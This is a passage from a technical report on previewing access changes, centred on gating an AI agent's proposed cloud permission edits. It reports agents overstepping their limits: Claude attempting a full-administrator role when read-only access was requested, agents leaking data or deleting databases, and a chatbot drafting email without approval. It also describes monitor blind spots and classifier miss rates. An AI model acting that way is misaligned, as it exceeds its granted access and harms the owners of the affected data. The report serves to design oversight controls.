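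Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008), in *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies*, compared the grid with the Windows XP interface in a study with 36 participants. They were engineering undergraduates without experience as administrators, according to Endert (2009), in *Visualization*. Apart from training, there were nine kinds of task, each in a small and a large version. Bauer (2009), in *Why Usability Can’t Be Just Skin Deep*, gives the share of participants who completed each one correctly. Five of the nine were:

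| Task | Small version: grid | Small version: Windows | Large version: grid | Large version: Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View permissions, complex | 94% | 17% | 100% | 39% |
| Change permissions, simple | 89% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Change permissions, complex | 61% | 0% | 67% | 17% |
| Compare groups | 89% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Resolve a conflict, complex | 89% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Across all 18 task versions, average accuracy was 84 percent with the grid and 56 percent with Windows. The grid's users were also faster in 14 of the 15 versions with enough data to compare times. The advantage came mainly from complex tasks, and the two interfaces were about equally good for simple edits.

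These figures overstate the effect of the display, because the grid also resolved conflicts differently. When a user belongs to two groups with conflicting rules, Windows usually lets a denial override a permission, whereas the grid applied the most recent rule. Bauer acknowledges that the experiment could not separate the effects of the two changes.

The 2009 experiment by Reeder and colleagues did separate them. Its 54 participants were students in technical subjects who had never been system administrators. They played a teaching assistant managing a music department's file server, which had about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. On the six tasks that tested conflicts, average accuracy was 33.3 percent for the 18 participants who used Windows, 41.7 percent for the 18 who used the grid with the Windows conflict rule, and 70.4 percent for the 18 who used the grid with a new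 rule that let specific rules override general ones.

The display by itself therefore added only 8.4 percentage points, and the new conflict rule added another 28.7. The researchers do not report whether the 8.4 points are statistically significant. The small average also hides large differences between tasks, as the results for the two groups with the Windows rule show:

| Task | What the participant had to achieve | Grid | Windows |
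|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | Add Charles to a group without letting its denials remove his access | 6% | 0% |
| Kent | Move Kent to another group so that he loses access | 88% | 78% |
| Lance | Remove Lance from a group without letting him read the grade book | 39% | 0% |
| Adria | Remove Adria from a group and make sure she can read the lecture notes | 83% | 39% |
| Jana | Give Jana access to a file despite a denial for one of her groups | 11% | 44% |
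| Pablo | Give Pablo access to a file despite a denial for one of his groups | 22% | 39% |

The grid helped most in the Lance and Adria tasks, where removing someone from a group had a side effect. One of Lance's groups was denied access to the grade book, so when he left that group, another group's permission took effect and gave him access. None of the 18 Windows users ended with the right permissions, compared with seven of the 18 grid users. The other 11 grid users failed even though they could see the effective permissions.

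The grid's users did worse than the Windows users with Jana and Pablo. Clicking a red square created a permission for Jana, but the square stayed red because her group's denial still applied. The grid showed the result of the rules but not which rule was responsible. A preview should therefore identify the statement behind each finding, as AWS's checks do for failures.

### Whether the results apply to reviewers of cloud policies

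In AWS, a denial always overrides a permission, so a reviewer there cannot benefit from the new conflict rule that produced most of the improvement in 2009. The comparison between the two groups with the Windows rule is a fairer guide. Even in that comparison, the Jana and Pablo tasks are weak evidence about reviewing, because they required participants to repair a policy, while a reviewer can reject a change and leave the repair to its author.

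The Lance task is closer to a review, since success depended on noticing an edit's side effects. AWS has the same problem, because removing a user from a group also removes the group's denials. Viewing tasks are closer still, and the grid did very well on the complex ones in 2008. The experiments make it likely that showing effective permissions helps reviewers find side effects, but they give no reliable figure for how much.

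Cloud policies are also much larger than the file server in the experiment. A grid needs a row for every file and a column for every user, but an AWS policy can cover files that do not exist yet and make access depend on the sender's network. Findings can describe such access, but none of these studies tested findings, or showed participants an access difference and asked whether to approve it. The comparison of two policies by 41 people, described at the beginning, is closer to this, but they had to work out the difference themselves. *Visualization for Access Control Policy Analysis Results Using Multi-level Grids* observes that researchers have paid little attention to how people interpret the results of policy analysis.

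Participants in the grid experiments knew that their job was to manage permissions, and they were told who should have access. Someone reviewing a software update may be thinking mainly about the code. In *Studying Access-Control Usability in the Lab*, Vaniea, Bauer and colleagues investigated what happens when permissions are not the main task. Participants managed albums on a photo-sharing website and received emails asking them to add titles or rotate pictures. Some albums also had the wrong permissions. Some participants could see the permissions under each photo or album, while others had to open another page.

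In the first of the four studies, only 67 percent of the 26 participants noticed any permission error without a reminder, and none noticed all the permission errors, whereas participants corrected 86 percent of the errors in titles. In the second study, the display helped people notice errors, but 53 percent of participants corrected permissions in three or fewer of the 12 tasks before a reminder. They corrected over 90 percent of spelling errors. The fourth study, an online study of just over 600 people, also found that some of the displays helped, but only four of the 62 people who saw permissions under the photos corrected every error.

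Misunderstanding the rules does not explain these results. In the third study, participants correctly answered an average of 91 percent of questions about the intended permissions, but only 11 of 31 checked permissions in more than half of the tasks. People also checked more often when an email stressed who should see the photos.

Some participants in the first study noticed an error but left it alone because the album belonged to someone else, who they assumed knew what they were doing. A reviewer could easily make the same assumption about a developer. The studies did not involve professional reviewers, and a company can make permission review part of someone's job. Even so, the results suggest that showing an accurate finding beside a code change is not enough. A pipeline should require a separate decision on the access change, but rarely enough that reviewers keep reading the findings.

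### Decision table

If several rows apply to a change, it needs every approval they call for.

| Result of the analysis | Who decides | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the previous version and within the reference policy, with all relevant policies included | The pipeline passes it | Nothing further |
| Equivalent to the previous version but outside the reference policy | The pipeline passes the edit, and a security reviewer examines the existing access separately | Whether anyone approved the existing access, and whether the reason still holds |
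| Revoked access that appears in recent logs | The owner of the affected program or account | Who will lose what, and when they last used it |
| Revoked access that does not appear in recent logs | The owner of the affected program or account | Older records, and any yearly jobs or emergency accounts |
| Newly granted access within the reference policy | The pipeline passes it | The total increase, at the next comparison with the last fully reviewed version |
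| Newly granted access outside the reference policy | A security reviewer | The findings, the statement responsible, and whether a narrower grant would do |
| Public access, or access on the list of critical actions and resources | The owner of the resource and a security reviewer | Which data or controls the change exposes |
| New indirect access | Whoever would have to approve the final access if someone requested it directly | The steps, and which of them the change makes possible |
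| A timeout, an error or a missing policy | A security reviewer, while the existing policy stays in force | Which question the analysis left unanswered |

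## Describing an AI agent's permission change before it is made

An AI agent with access to a cloud account can change a live policy during a conversation, without going through a deployment pipeline. The analysis therefore has to run after the agent proposes the change and before it takes effect. The person who approves the change may never have read an access policy.

In this constructed example, a company keeps 5,000 files in a storage bucket called company-files. They include 40 reports, in the folder reports/q3/, and 300 invoices. The bucket's policy has one statement, which lets an outside auditor's account read the invoices. A user asks an agent to share the 40 third-quarter reports with a partner company's account. The agent writes a new policy to a file called share.json and proposes this command:

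```
aws s3api put-bucket-policy --bucket company-files --policy file://share.json
```

The new policy lets the partner's account read `company-files/*`, which matches every file in the bucket. Vatsa and colleagues warn that a model could make a similar mistake by writing `project-*` when it should write `project-data/*`. The command also replaces the whole policy, so it would delete the auditor's statement, which the agent left out.

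A preview of this change takes seven steps:

1. Intercept the agent's tool call, the message with which it runs a command or uses an outside service.
2. Work out the resulting policy without applying it.
3. Compute the access difference.
4. Compare the difference with what the user asked for.
5. Describe the result to whoever decides.
6. Tie the approval to that exact change and to the current state of the bucket.
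7. Make the change and check the result.

### Intercepting the call and working out the result

The program that intercepts the call, here called the gate, cannot rely on the text of a command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which deletes only temporary files in one project but source code in another, because a separate file defines what "clean" does. An agent could likewise run a script that contains the put-bucket-policy command. The gate should therefore intercept requests as they leave for the cloud service, when each one includes the bucket's name and the full policy. The agent must also have no credentials that let it bypass the gate.

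AWS Labs already publishes a tool server for agents that can ask for consent before any operation that is not read-only, although this setting is off by default. Another AWS Labs server issues a token after each step of a workflow, so an agent cannot skip a security scan or an explanation to the user. The same technique could make an access preview mandatory.

Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records its effects, and restores the earlier state if an automatic approver rejects them. This works for local files, but Caper cannot undo a write to a remote service, so the gate has to calculate the effect of a permission change on a live bucket before it is made.

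AWS's preview API can do part of the calculation. The gate submits the proposed policy, waits for the analysis to finish and retrieves the findings. The gate must translate the agent's command carefully. For example, AWS says that previewing the deletion of a bucket policy requires submitting an empty string. If the gate left the field out, the preview would show no change.

According to AWS's *Previewing access in Amazon S3 console*, the console's preview combines the policy with other settings, including the bucket's access control list, its public-access settings and its access points, which are additional ways to reach the bucket, each with its own policy. In the example, a preview should show a new finding for the partner and a resolved one for the auditor. But each finding reports that an outside principal has access to the bucket, so sharing 40 files could look the same as sharing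 5,000. The gate can tell these cases apart by listing the files and testing each name against both policies.

Asking a language model to predict the effects would be simpler, but Wu and colleagues found a drawback. They prepared 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, and gave each a harmless twin with the same request and command. These are the results for one automatic approver with different information:

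| Information about effects | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed by running the command | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented harm, but the approver still blocked most of the harmless twins because it remained unsure what the tool would do. An exact calculation from the policies removes that doubt, so it should work more like observation, but the experiment did not include permission changes.

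### Comparing the change with the request

Let O and N again be the requests allowed before and after the change, and let R be the access the user asked the agent to grant. Three sets show where the change departs from the request:

```
granted beyond the request     =  (N − O) − R
requested but still denied     =  R − N
revoked                        =  O − N
```

If each combination of account and file counts as one request, N − O contains 5,000 requests and R contains 40, so the change grants 4,960 more than the user wanted. It allows every request in R, but it also revokes the auditor's 300 requests, which make up O − N, and the user did not ask to revoke anything. If the agent had misspelled the folder's name in a narrower policy, the partner might have received no access, and R − N would contain all 40 requests.

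AWS's check for new access can make the same comparison without a list of files. The gate adds a statement for the 40 reports to the old policy and uses the result as the reference policy. The agent's policy fails because it allows access that the reference does not. Running the check with the two policies swapped also returns FAIL, because the agent's policy lacks the auditor's access.

R is the difficult input because the user wrote a sentence, not a policy. If the agent translated the sentence itself, it could repeat its own misunderstanding, and the comparison would miss the error. A separate program can instead propose a list of files for the user to confirm. This also settles whether to share future reports, which the request leaves open. The pattern reports/q3/\* would include reports added next month, but a list of 40 names would not.

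### What the approver sees

The raw command, the text difference and the access difference give an approver very different amounts of information about the same change:

| | Raw command | Text difference | Access difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change** | `put-bucket-policy --bucket company-files --policy file://share.json` | `- allow auditor: read invoices/*` and `+ allow partner: read *` | Incomparable: some access granted, other access revoked |
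| **Grants** | No information | The partner can read "\*" | The partner's account can read all 5,000 files, 4,960 more than the user requested, and any files added later |
| **Revocations** | No information | One deleted statement | The auditor's account can no longer read 300 invoices |
| **Unknowns** | No information | No information | Whether the partner can decrypt 60 of the files, because the gate could not read their encryption key's policy |
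| **Assumptions** | No information | No information | The partner's administrator passes the access on to users, and no organization-wide limit blocks it |

An expert could work out the main problem from the text diff, but still wouldn't know how many files the asterisk covers. The raw command doesn't even include the policy. Yet Cloudscape, AWS's design system, advises developers to show the command in an agent's approval dialog so that the user can verify what will run.

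A prompt based on the access difference could read:

```
You asked to share the 40 third-quarter reports with the partner's account.

This change would let that account read all 5,000 files in company-files, and any files added later. It would also stop the auditor's account from reading 300 invoices.

Unknown: whether the partner can decrypt 60 of the files.
Undo: restoring the old policy ends the partner's access, but does not
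recall files that the partner has already downloaded.
```

The line about undoing the change reflects a finding in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The software practitioners in the study cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

Nothing in the prompt comes from the agent's own account, because even a truthful description of this change, such as "sharing the reports with the partner", could persuade a person to approve it when they shouldn't. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automatic reviewer for the same reason, so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call".

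*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval screen based on similar principles. The screen quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient that a trusted monitor recorded. It then describes the pending action and the relevant earlier steps in a single statement. Each claim links to its evidence, and the screen marks any evidence that is missing.

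Their design can also detect a kind of leak that the access difference doesn't show. Suppose the agent had earlier pasted salary records into one of the 40 reports. A policy that shared exactly those 40 files would pass every comparison above but still leak the salaries. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records which files the agent used to create others, so it can warn that the report contains data from a restricted file. It detected 107 of 120 violations in tests.

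If the user rejects the change, the agent can narrow the pattern to `reports/q3/*` and restore the auditor's statement. The gate then repeats the full analysis on the new version, which would give the partner access to 40 files, take access from nobody, and make no changes beyond the request.

### Tying the approval to one change

The user's approval should cover only what share.json contained when the user approved it, because the agent could edit the file before the command runs. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend that an approval cover one exact intent, including its content, targets, identity, time and preconditions. If any of these changes or the approval expires, the system has to ask again.

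Here the gate would record the full text of the new policy, the bucket, the identity making the change, the old policy and an expiry time. It needs the old policy because a colleague might add a statement for another company while the user is reading the prompt. The agent's command would then erase that statement, and the preview would not have shown the loss. The gate therefore reads the live policy again just before it sends the command, and starts over if anything has changed. It also lists the files again, since a new file in reports/q3/ would bring the total to 41.

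After the change, the gate reads the policy back from AWS and recomputes the access difference from what is in force. This catches an edit someone made between the last check and the command. The slides' rule for this step is that the agent's own report is not evidence.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's widely used coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate for prompts does not prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

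More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew it was a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) blocked it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a classifier that reads each proposed action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had blocked.

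People also became less careful as a session went on, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. Each saw only one dangerous prompt, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. The study shows that people often approve dangerous commands in ordinary prompts, but it did not test whether they would still do so if the prompt described the difference in access, such as 4,960 extra files.

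Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

Anthropic made automatic review the default for several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283.

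### The case for automatic review and the case for better descriptions

Better descriptions do seem to help. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 proposed actions each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers equally among four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
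| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organizing those facts around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by another 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the plausible range was from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they had only 12 decisions to make. Someone who sees hundreds of prompts, almost all harmless, would probably do worse.

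In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found a similar weakness among 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. People who decided on every action blocked only 59.6 percent of those that went beyond the task.

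In another group, a model allowed eight of the actions and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven that went too far, but participants blocked only 53.9 percent of those seven and approved the rest.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance, such as "never delete anything", and blocked even less. This was mainly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. Some of the seven actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action let the agent read their bank transactions, which the task did not require.

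These results favor automatic review for catching mistakes, but the reviewer can also lack information. In its earlier article, Anthropic reports that its classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

As that article describes it, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results. In the shared-reports example, it could detect that "\*" is broader than "reports". It could not detect that the bucket holds 5,000 files or that the old policy admits the auditor, because both facts would have come from tool results. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public.

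Automatic review can catch some excessive permissions. In an incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the attempt because the role did not match the request. But Anthropic gives no separate figures for permission changes, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

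A good description of an access difference is worth producing even if no person reads it, because it can also improve automatic review. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with Caper, which gave the same model a report of each command's observed effects, harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent in the tasks with hidden dangers and from 14.8 to 10.0 percent in another set of tasks.

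It makes sense to check a permission change with the exact comparison first. If the change grants only what the user confirmed, revokes nothing and leaves nothing unknown, the gate can let it through, unless the organization requires a person to approve all outside sharing. If the change exceeds the request, the gate can return it to the agent with the reason, for example "4,960 files beyond the request". The user in the example might then see only the corrected version. If the agent cannot find a narrower change, someone would lose access, or an important fact is missing, a person decides.

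This keeps prompts rare and leaves people to answer the questions that depend on context. AWS recommends both automated and human review of agents' permissions, because automated analysis can cover every role every day, while people know whether a change was expected or whether upcoming work needs an unused permission.

Users also need to know who made the decision. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents and found that they often offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could hardly inspect or control. With one permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. A gate should record which changes it approved automatically and why.

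### Tools that already preview an agent's changes

The closest deployed example is a Microsoft agent that suggests changes to Conditional Access policies, which set the conditions for signing in, such as a second identity check. According to Microsoft's *How to review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access optimization agent*, an administrator reviewing a change to an existing policy sees a list of the details that would change, which are also highlighted in the policy's text. The administrator can also download a list of the affected users and applications, and a graph of past sign-ins shows the policy's potential impact.

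Microsoft says the agent cannot change an existing policy until an administrator approves the suggestion. It creates new policies in report-only mode, which records what a policy would do without enforcing it. The S3 example lacks this safeguard, since a bucket policy takes effect as soon as AWS accepts it.

Microsoft's screen shows much more than a text diff, but it does not fully separate new access from revoked access. Its list of affected users does not by itself show how each user's access would change, and its graph of past sign-ins has the same gaps as log replay. The screen also includes the agent's explanation of its own reasoning, which an administrator might find more persuasive than the evidence.

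The S3 console's preview shows how a policy edit would change access, but AWS built it for people who edit policies themselves, and they can save without using it. An agent that sends its command directly to AWS doesn't open the console, so it doesn't see the preview.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) describes Microsoft's test of its agent, in which 162 identity administrators did four tasks, such as merging similar policies and finding missing ones. Those with the agent's suggestions scored 48 percent higher and, at equal accuracy, worked 43 percent faster. On the task of finding missing policies, the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 out of 1, so even the assisted administrators made many mistakes.

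The trial measured whether suggestions helped administrators find the right answer, not whether they noticed a wrong suggestion. Bono and colleagues also did not measure overreliance on the agent. No published experiment appears to have shown people an access difference for an agent's proposed policy and recorded whether they approved the policy. Such an experiment could give reviewers correct and faulty versions of changes like the one to the shared reports, shown as the raw command, the text difference or the access difference. Most of the changes should be harmless, as they are in real work, because people who expect half the requests to be dangerous will read more carefully than they normally do.

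## Which other agent actions can be described this way

An agent that can edit a bucket's policy can often also open a port in a firewall, make a code repository public, connect an outside app to a mailbox, run a script or send files to another company. A gate can preview such an action as exactly as it previewed the shared reports if four conditions hold:

1. The rules that decide access have an exact meaning, so a program can work out whether any given request succeeds.
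2. The program can read the complete current state, including every rule that applies and the members of every group.
3. The result of the action is predictable. Replacing a bucket's policy leaves exactly the new policy in force, whereas running a script can have almost any effect.
4. There is a clear baseline, such as the previous version, a reference policy or the user's request.

Even the shared reports did not fully meet the second condition, because the gate could not read the policy of one encryption key. The prompt listed that policy as unknown and was still useful. An unpredictable result is a more serious problem, because the gate then has nothing definite to compare.

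### Comparing two versions of a firewall

A firewall allows or blocks network traffic according to rules. Each packet (a small unit of network data) has a source address, a destination address and usually a port number, which identifies a service on the destination machine. Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches a packet and ignore the rest, so the order of the rules matters, unlike in an AWS policy.

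In this constructed example, a company's internal network uses the addresses 10.0.0.0/8. Guests have 10.1.0.0/16 and staff have the rest. Staff can reach a database server on port 5432. A user asks an agent to let them also reach a second database on port 5433 of the same server, and the agent adds one rule at the top of the server's list:

```
added    allow   from 10.0.0.0/8    to ports 5432-5433
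rule 1   deny    from 10.1.0.0/16   to any port
rule 2   allow   from 10.0.0.0/8    to port 5432
rule 3   deny    everything
```

The text difference is a single allow rule that includes the right port. To find its effect, a program works out which packets each rule decides, namely those that match it and no earlier rule. The two versions then reduce to:

```
old = staff and port 5432
new = (staff or guest) and (port 5432 or port 5433)
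```

No packet satisfies "old and not new", so the edit revokes nothing. The packets that satisfy "new and not old" fall into three of nine groups:

| Source | Port 5432 | Port 5433 | Other ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Allowed before and after | Newly allowed | Denied before and after |
| Guests | Newly allowed | Newly allowed | Denied before and after |
| Outside the company | Denied before and after | Denied before and after | Denied before and after |

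Staff gain port 5433, as the user wanted, but guests gain both ports because the new rule comes before the one that used to block them. If the agent moves its rule below rule 1, only the intended change remains.

Nine groups are easy to list, but the number grows quickly as rules are added. If the last of n rules covers everything and each of the others covers one range per field, the ranges cut a field into at most 2n − 1 pieces. A typical firewall checks five fields: two addresses, two ports and the protocol. 100 rules could therefore produce up to 199^5 groups, or about 312 billion. Real rules reuse the same ranges, so they produce far fewer.

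The solver-based Margrave, by Nelson, Barratt and colleagues, can compare the two versions without listing the groups. It can also trace each result to the rule responsible, which in the example is the added rule. A router's configuration may rewrite addresses and choose routes as well as filter packets, so Margrave divides it into a separate policy for each job and combines the policies in a query. The researchers tried the program on problems from networking forums and on a company's working firewall.

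Firewall rules meet the four conditions about as well as cloud policies do, but the result shows only who can connect. A guest who can reach the database still needs a password, so the preview should not describe the guest as able to read the data.

Similar rules now confine agents themselves. NVIDIA's OpenShell is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable policy comparison as one reason for adopting Cedar. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) applies solvers to permission changes in long-running agents.

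A smaller open-source project, *Policy Prover*, uses a solver to check the combined effect of a sandbox's network and file rules. It can detect problems such as a writable folder that overrides a read-only file system, or a wildcard port range that makes a list of permitted connections too broad. It checks what the current policy allows, so a preview would still need to compare two versions of the policy.

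Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) extends solver analysis to another rule language, CEL, which Google Cloud uses for conditions on roles. It presents a framework for proving properties of CEL expressions, partly because AI agents now write policies and may fit them too closely to existing tests. Google's log-replay simulator treats these conditions as unknown, and a solver could in principle resolve some of them.

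### Files, repositories, apps and scripts

File sharing is similar to the bucket example. A document service records who can open each file and which folders pass their permissions down, so a program can compute how a change would affect access. If the change creates a link that works for anyone who has it, the preview should say "anyone with the link", even if the user plans to send it to one colleague, because who can open the file depends on where people send the link.

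Making a private repository public is even easier to predict, because everyone can read it afterward. What they can read is less obvious, because Git, the system behind most code repositories, keeps earlier versions of files. A password that someone deleted last year may still be in the history, so a useful preview would search it for secrets.

When a user authorizes an outside app, the service grants it one or more scopes, which are broad permissions such as "read all mail". Suppose someone wants an app to collect invoices, but the narrowest available scope covers the whole mailbox. A gate can report exactly how far the scope exceeds the task, but not what the app's owner will do with the mail, because that happens on the owner's computers.

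Shell scripts fail the third condition. A script can carry out any computation, so no program can predict the result of every script, for the same reason that no program can always answer Harrison and colleagues' safety question. A trial run in a sandbox shows the effects of that run, but the next run may find different files or receive a different reply from a website. A gate can check each outside request as the script makes it, but when it blocks one, the earlier requests have already taken effect.

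| Action | Exact rules | Complete state | Predictable result | Clear baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall rules | Yes | Yes, if every firewall on the route is readable | Yes | The previous rules |
| File sharing | Yes | Mostly, but outside groups may be unreadable | Yes, except for where a link travels | Previous access and the user's request |
| Repository visibility | Yes | Yes, but finding secrets requires a search | Yes, for who can read it | The previous setting |
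| App authorizations | Yes, for each scope | Not for the app's own systems | Yes, for what the app may do | The access that the task needs |
| Shell scripts | Not for their overall effect | Rarely | No | Only the user's request |
| Data transfers | Yes, for who can read each location | Often not, if the recipient is outside | Yes, for a plain copy | The people who can read the original |

### Harm without a change in permission

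The table includes data transfers even though they usually involve no policy edit. Like many other harmful actions, they produce an empty access difference. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) mentions agents that leaked customer data, took important databases offline or deleted them while trying to complete a task. An agent can do all of this with permissions it already has.

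Suppose an agent may delete any database in an account, and it proposes to delete the one that holds customer orders. The deletion changes no policy, so it neither grants nor revokes access. The sales staff would still have permission to read the orders, but the orders would be gone. A preview that reported "no change in access" would be correct but dangerously misleading. The gate has to compare the data before and after the deletion instead. It could report the number of records that would disappear, the age of the latest backup, and whether the agent can delete that backup too. Access logs can also help, because they show who has recently read the database and would notice the loss.

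Copying a private file to a public folder exposes data, again without a policy edit. Here the gate can reuse effective-permission analysis by applying it to both locations:

```
people who could newly read the contents =
    people who can read the destination − people who can read the original
```

If six people can read a payroll file and an agent copies it to a folder that 30 people can read, including four of the six, the copy exposes the payroll to 26 more people. If the folder is public, the copy exposes it to everyone. Existing theory covers this calculation if we compare who can read the information before and after the copy, rather than the permissions on a location.

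The preview is exact only for a plain copy. If an agent instead puts a few salaries into a summary or an email, the gate needs a record of where those figures came from. The monitor by Hossain and colleagues, described earlier, tracks which files an agent used to create others. If the data goes to another company, the gate probably cannot read that company's permissions, so the preview should list the eventual readers as unknown.

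### State that changes after the preview

The payroll preview can also become wrong while the user is reading it. A colleague might make the destination folder public after the gate has counted 30 readers but before the agent copies the file. Counting again just before the copy makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because the folder's permissions could still change between the count and the copy.

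Some services close the gap by combining the check and the change. A program that reads a policy also receives a version marker, which it sends back with its edit. The service rejects the edit if anyone has changed the policy in the meantime. Google Cloud's allow policies have such a marker. A marker on the payroll file would not help in this example, because the change affects the folder. A mistaken deletion may be permanent, so it is safer to make the data unavailable first and destroy it after a delay.

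Access can also widen long after the agent has finished. If 30 people can read the folder today and someone opens it to the whole company next month, everyone gains access to the payroll. That later edit changes permissions, so a preview can catch it, provided the preview describes the files in the folder at that time.

### Previewing changes to an agent's own permissions

Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is the AWS service that controls which tools agents may call. It treats each tool call as an access request, which passes through a gateway. Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer, calls the gateway "the singular hole in the box" because the agent runs in an isolated environment and cannot send anything out another way.

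AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how the calls become Cedar requests. The service first generates a schema from the tools' descriptions. When an agent for an online store tries to apply a bulk discount to an order of 73 limited-edition items, the request has these parts:

| Part of the request | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
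| Principal | The signed-in user, with details such as customer tier | The user's sign-in token |
| Action | Apply a bulk discount | The tool that the agent calls |
| Resource | The gateway | The service |
| Circumstances | Quantity 73, product type "limited edition" | The arguments that the model writes |

AWS uses this store to demonstrate a comparison. The old policy allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. An editor adds "and the quantity is over 200" to the exception. The extra condition looks stricter, but it narrows the exception and therefore widens the permission:

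```
old = quantity at least 50, and not limited edition
new = quantity at least 50, and not (limited edition and quantity over 200)

new and not old = limited edition, and quantity from 50 to 200
```

The 73-item order is one of the newly allowed requests. Cedar Analysis labels discounts "More permissive" and labels refunds, which the edit does not affect, "Equivalent".

The service runs other checks automatically. While someone is writing a rule, it looks for rules that allow or deny everything and for impossible conditions, such as a customer who belongs to both the Gold and the Platinum tier. When someone attaches the rules to a gateway, the service analyzes them together and rejects the set if any rules conflict or are redundant. The discount edit contains no such error, so a team that wants to see its effect needs to run the comparison, which AWS offers in an open-source command-line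 tool.

These rules meet the conditions for a preview unusually well. Cedar rules have an exact meaning, the service has all the rules for the gateway, and the previous version is an obvious baseline. A gate could report exactly which tool calls a rule change would newly permit. The gateway hides tools that the rules always deny, so the gate should also report any tool that the change would make visible to the agent for the first time.

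The comparison is less reliable about what those calls do, because the proof covers every possible set of arguments but does not establish whether the arguments are true. The customer tier comes from the sign-in token, which the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the product types. If the model left "limited edition" off the list for an order of limited-edition items, the exception would not apply, and the gateway would allow the discount unless the tool itself checked the order.

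In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts and analyzes rules for agents. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the service can propose rule updates from records of an agent's recent activity. Before accepting a change, a team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. Greenlight also flags paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.

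Seeing which calls a change would block is useful when a company tightens its rules. If the proposals come from an agent's own activity, many will probably loosen the rules, so reviewers also need to see which calls would be newly permitted. They also need to compare each change with a baseline older than the last update, or small increases in access can add up, as they did for the nightly job.

### Rules about sequences of actions

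Cedar evaluates each request by itself. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) argues that this was generally enough for traditional applications, because their code fixed the order of the steps. An agent chooses the order as it works, so a tool call that is safe on its own may be harmful after certain other calls.

In 2026 AWS added Dogwood, a policy language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that these conditions can require an earlier event within a set period, count events, or add up their values. In one example, a policy permits a sale of shares only if someone approved that stock and number of shares within the past hour.

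AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives further examples for a bank's customer-service agent. It may transfer money only if it has verified the customer's identity for the same account in the past 15 minutes. A refund over $500 requires a supervisor's approval of that charge in the past 30 minutes. Another rule limits the total amount of the agent's transfers. In simplified notation:

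```
forbid   transfer
if       the transfers requested in this session over the past 12 hours,
         including this one, add up to more than $50,000
```

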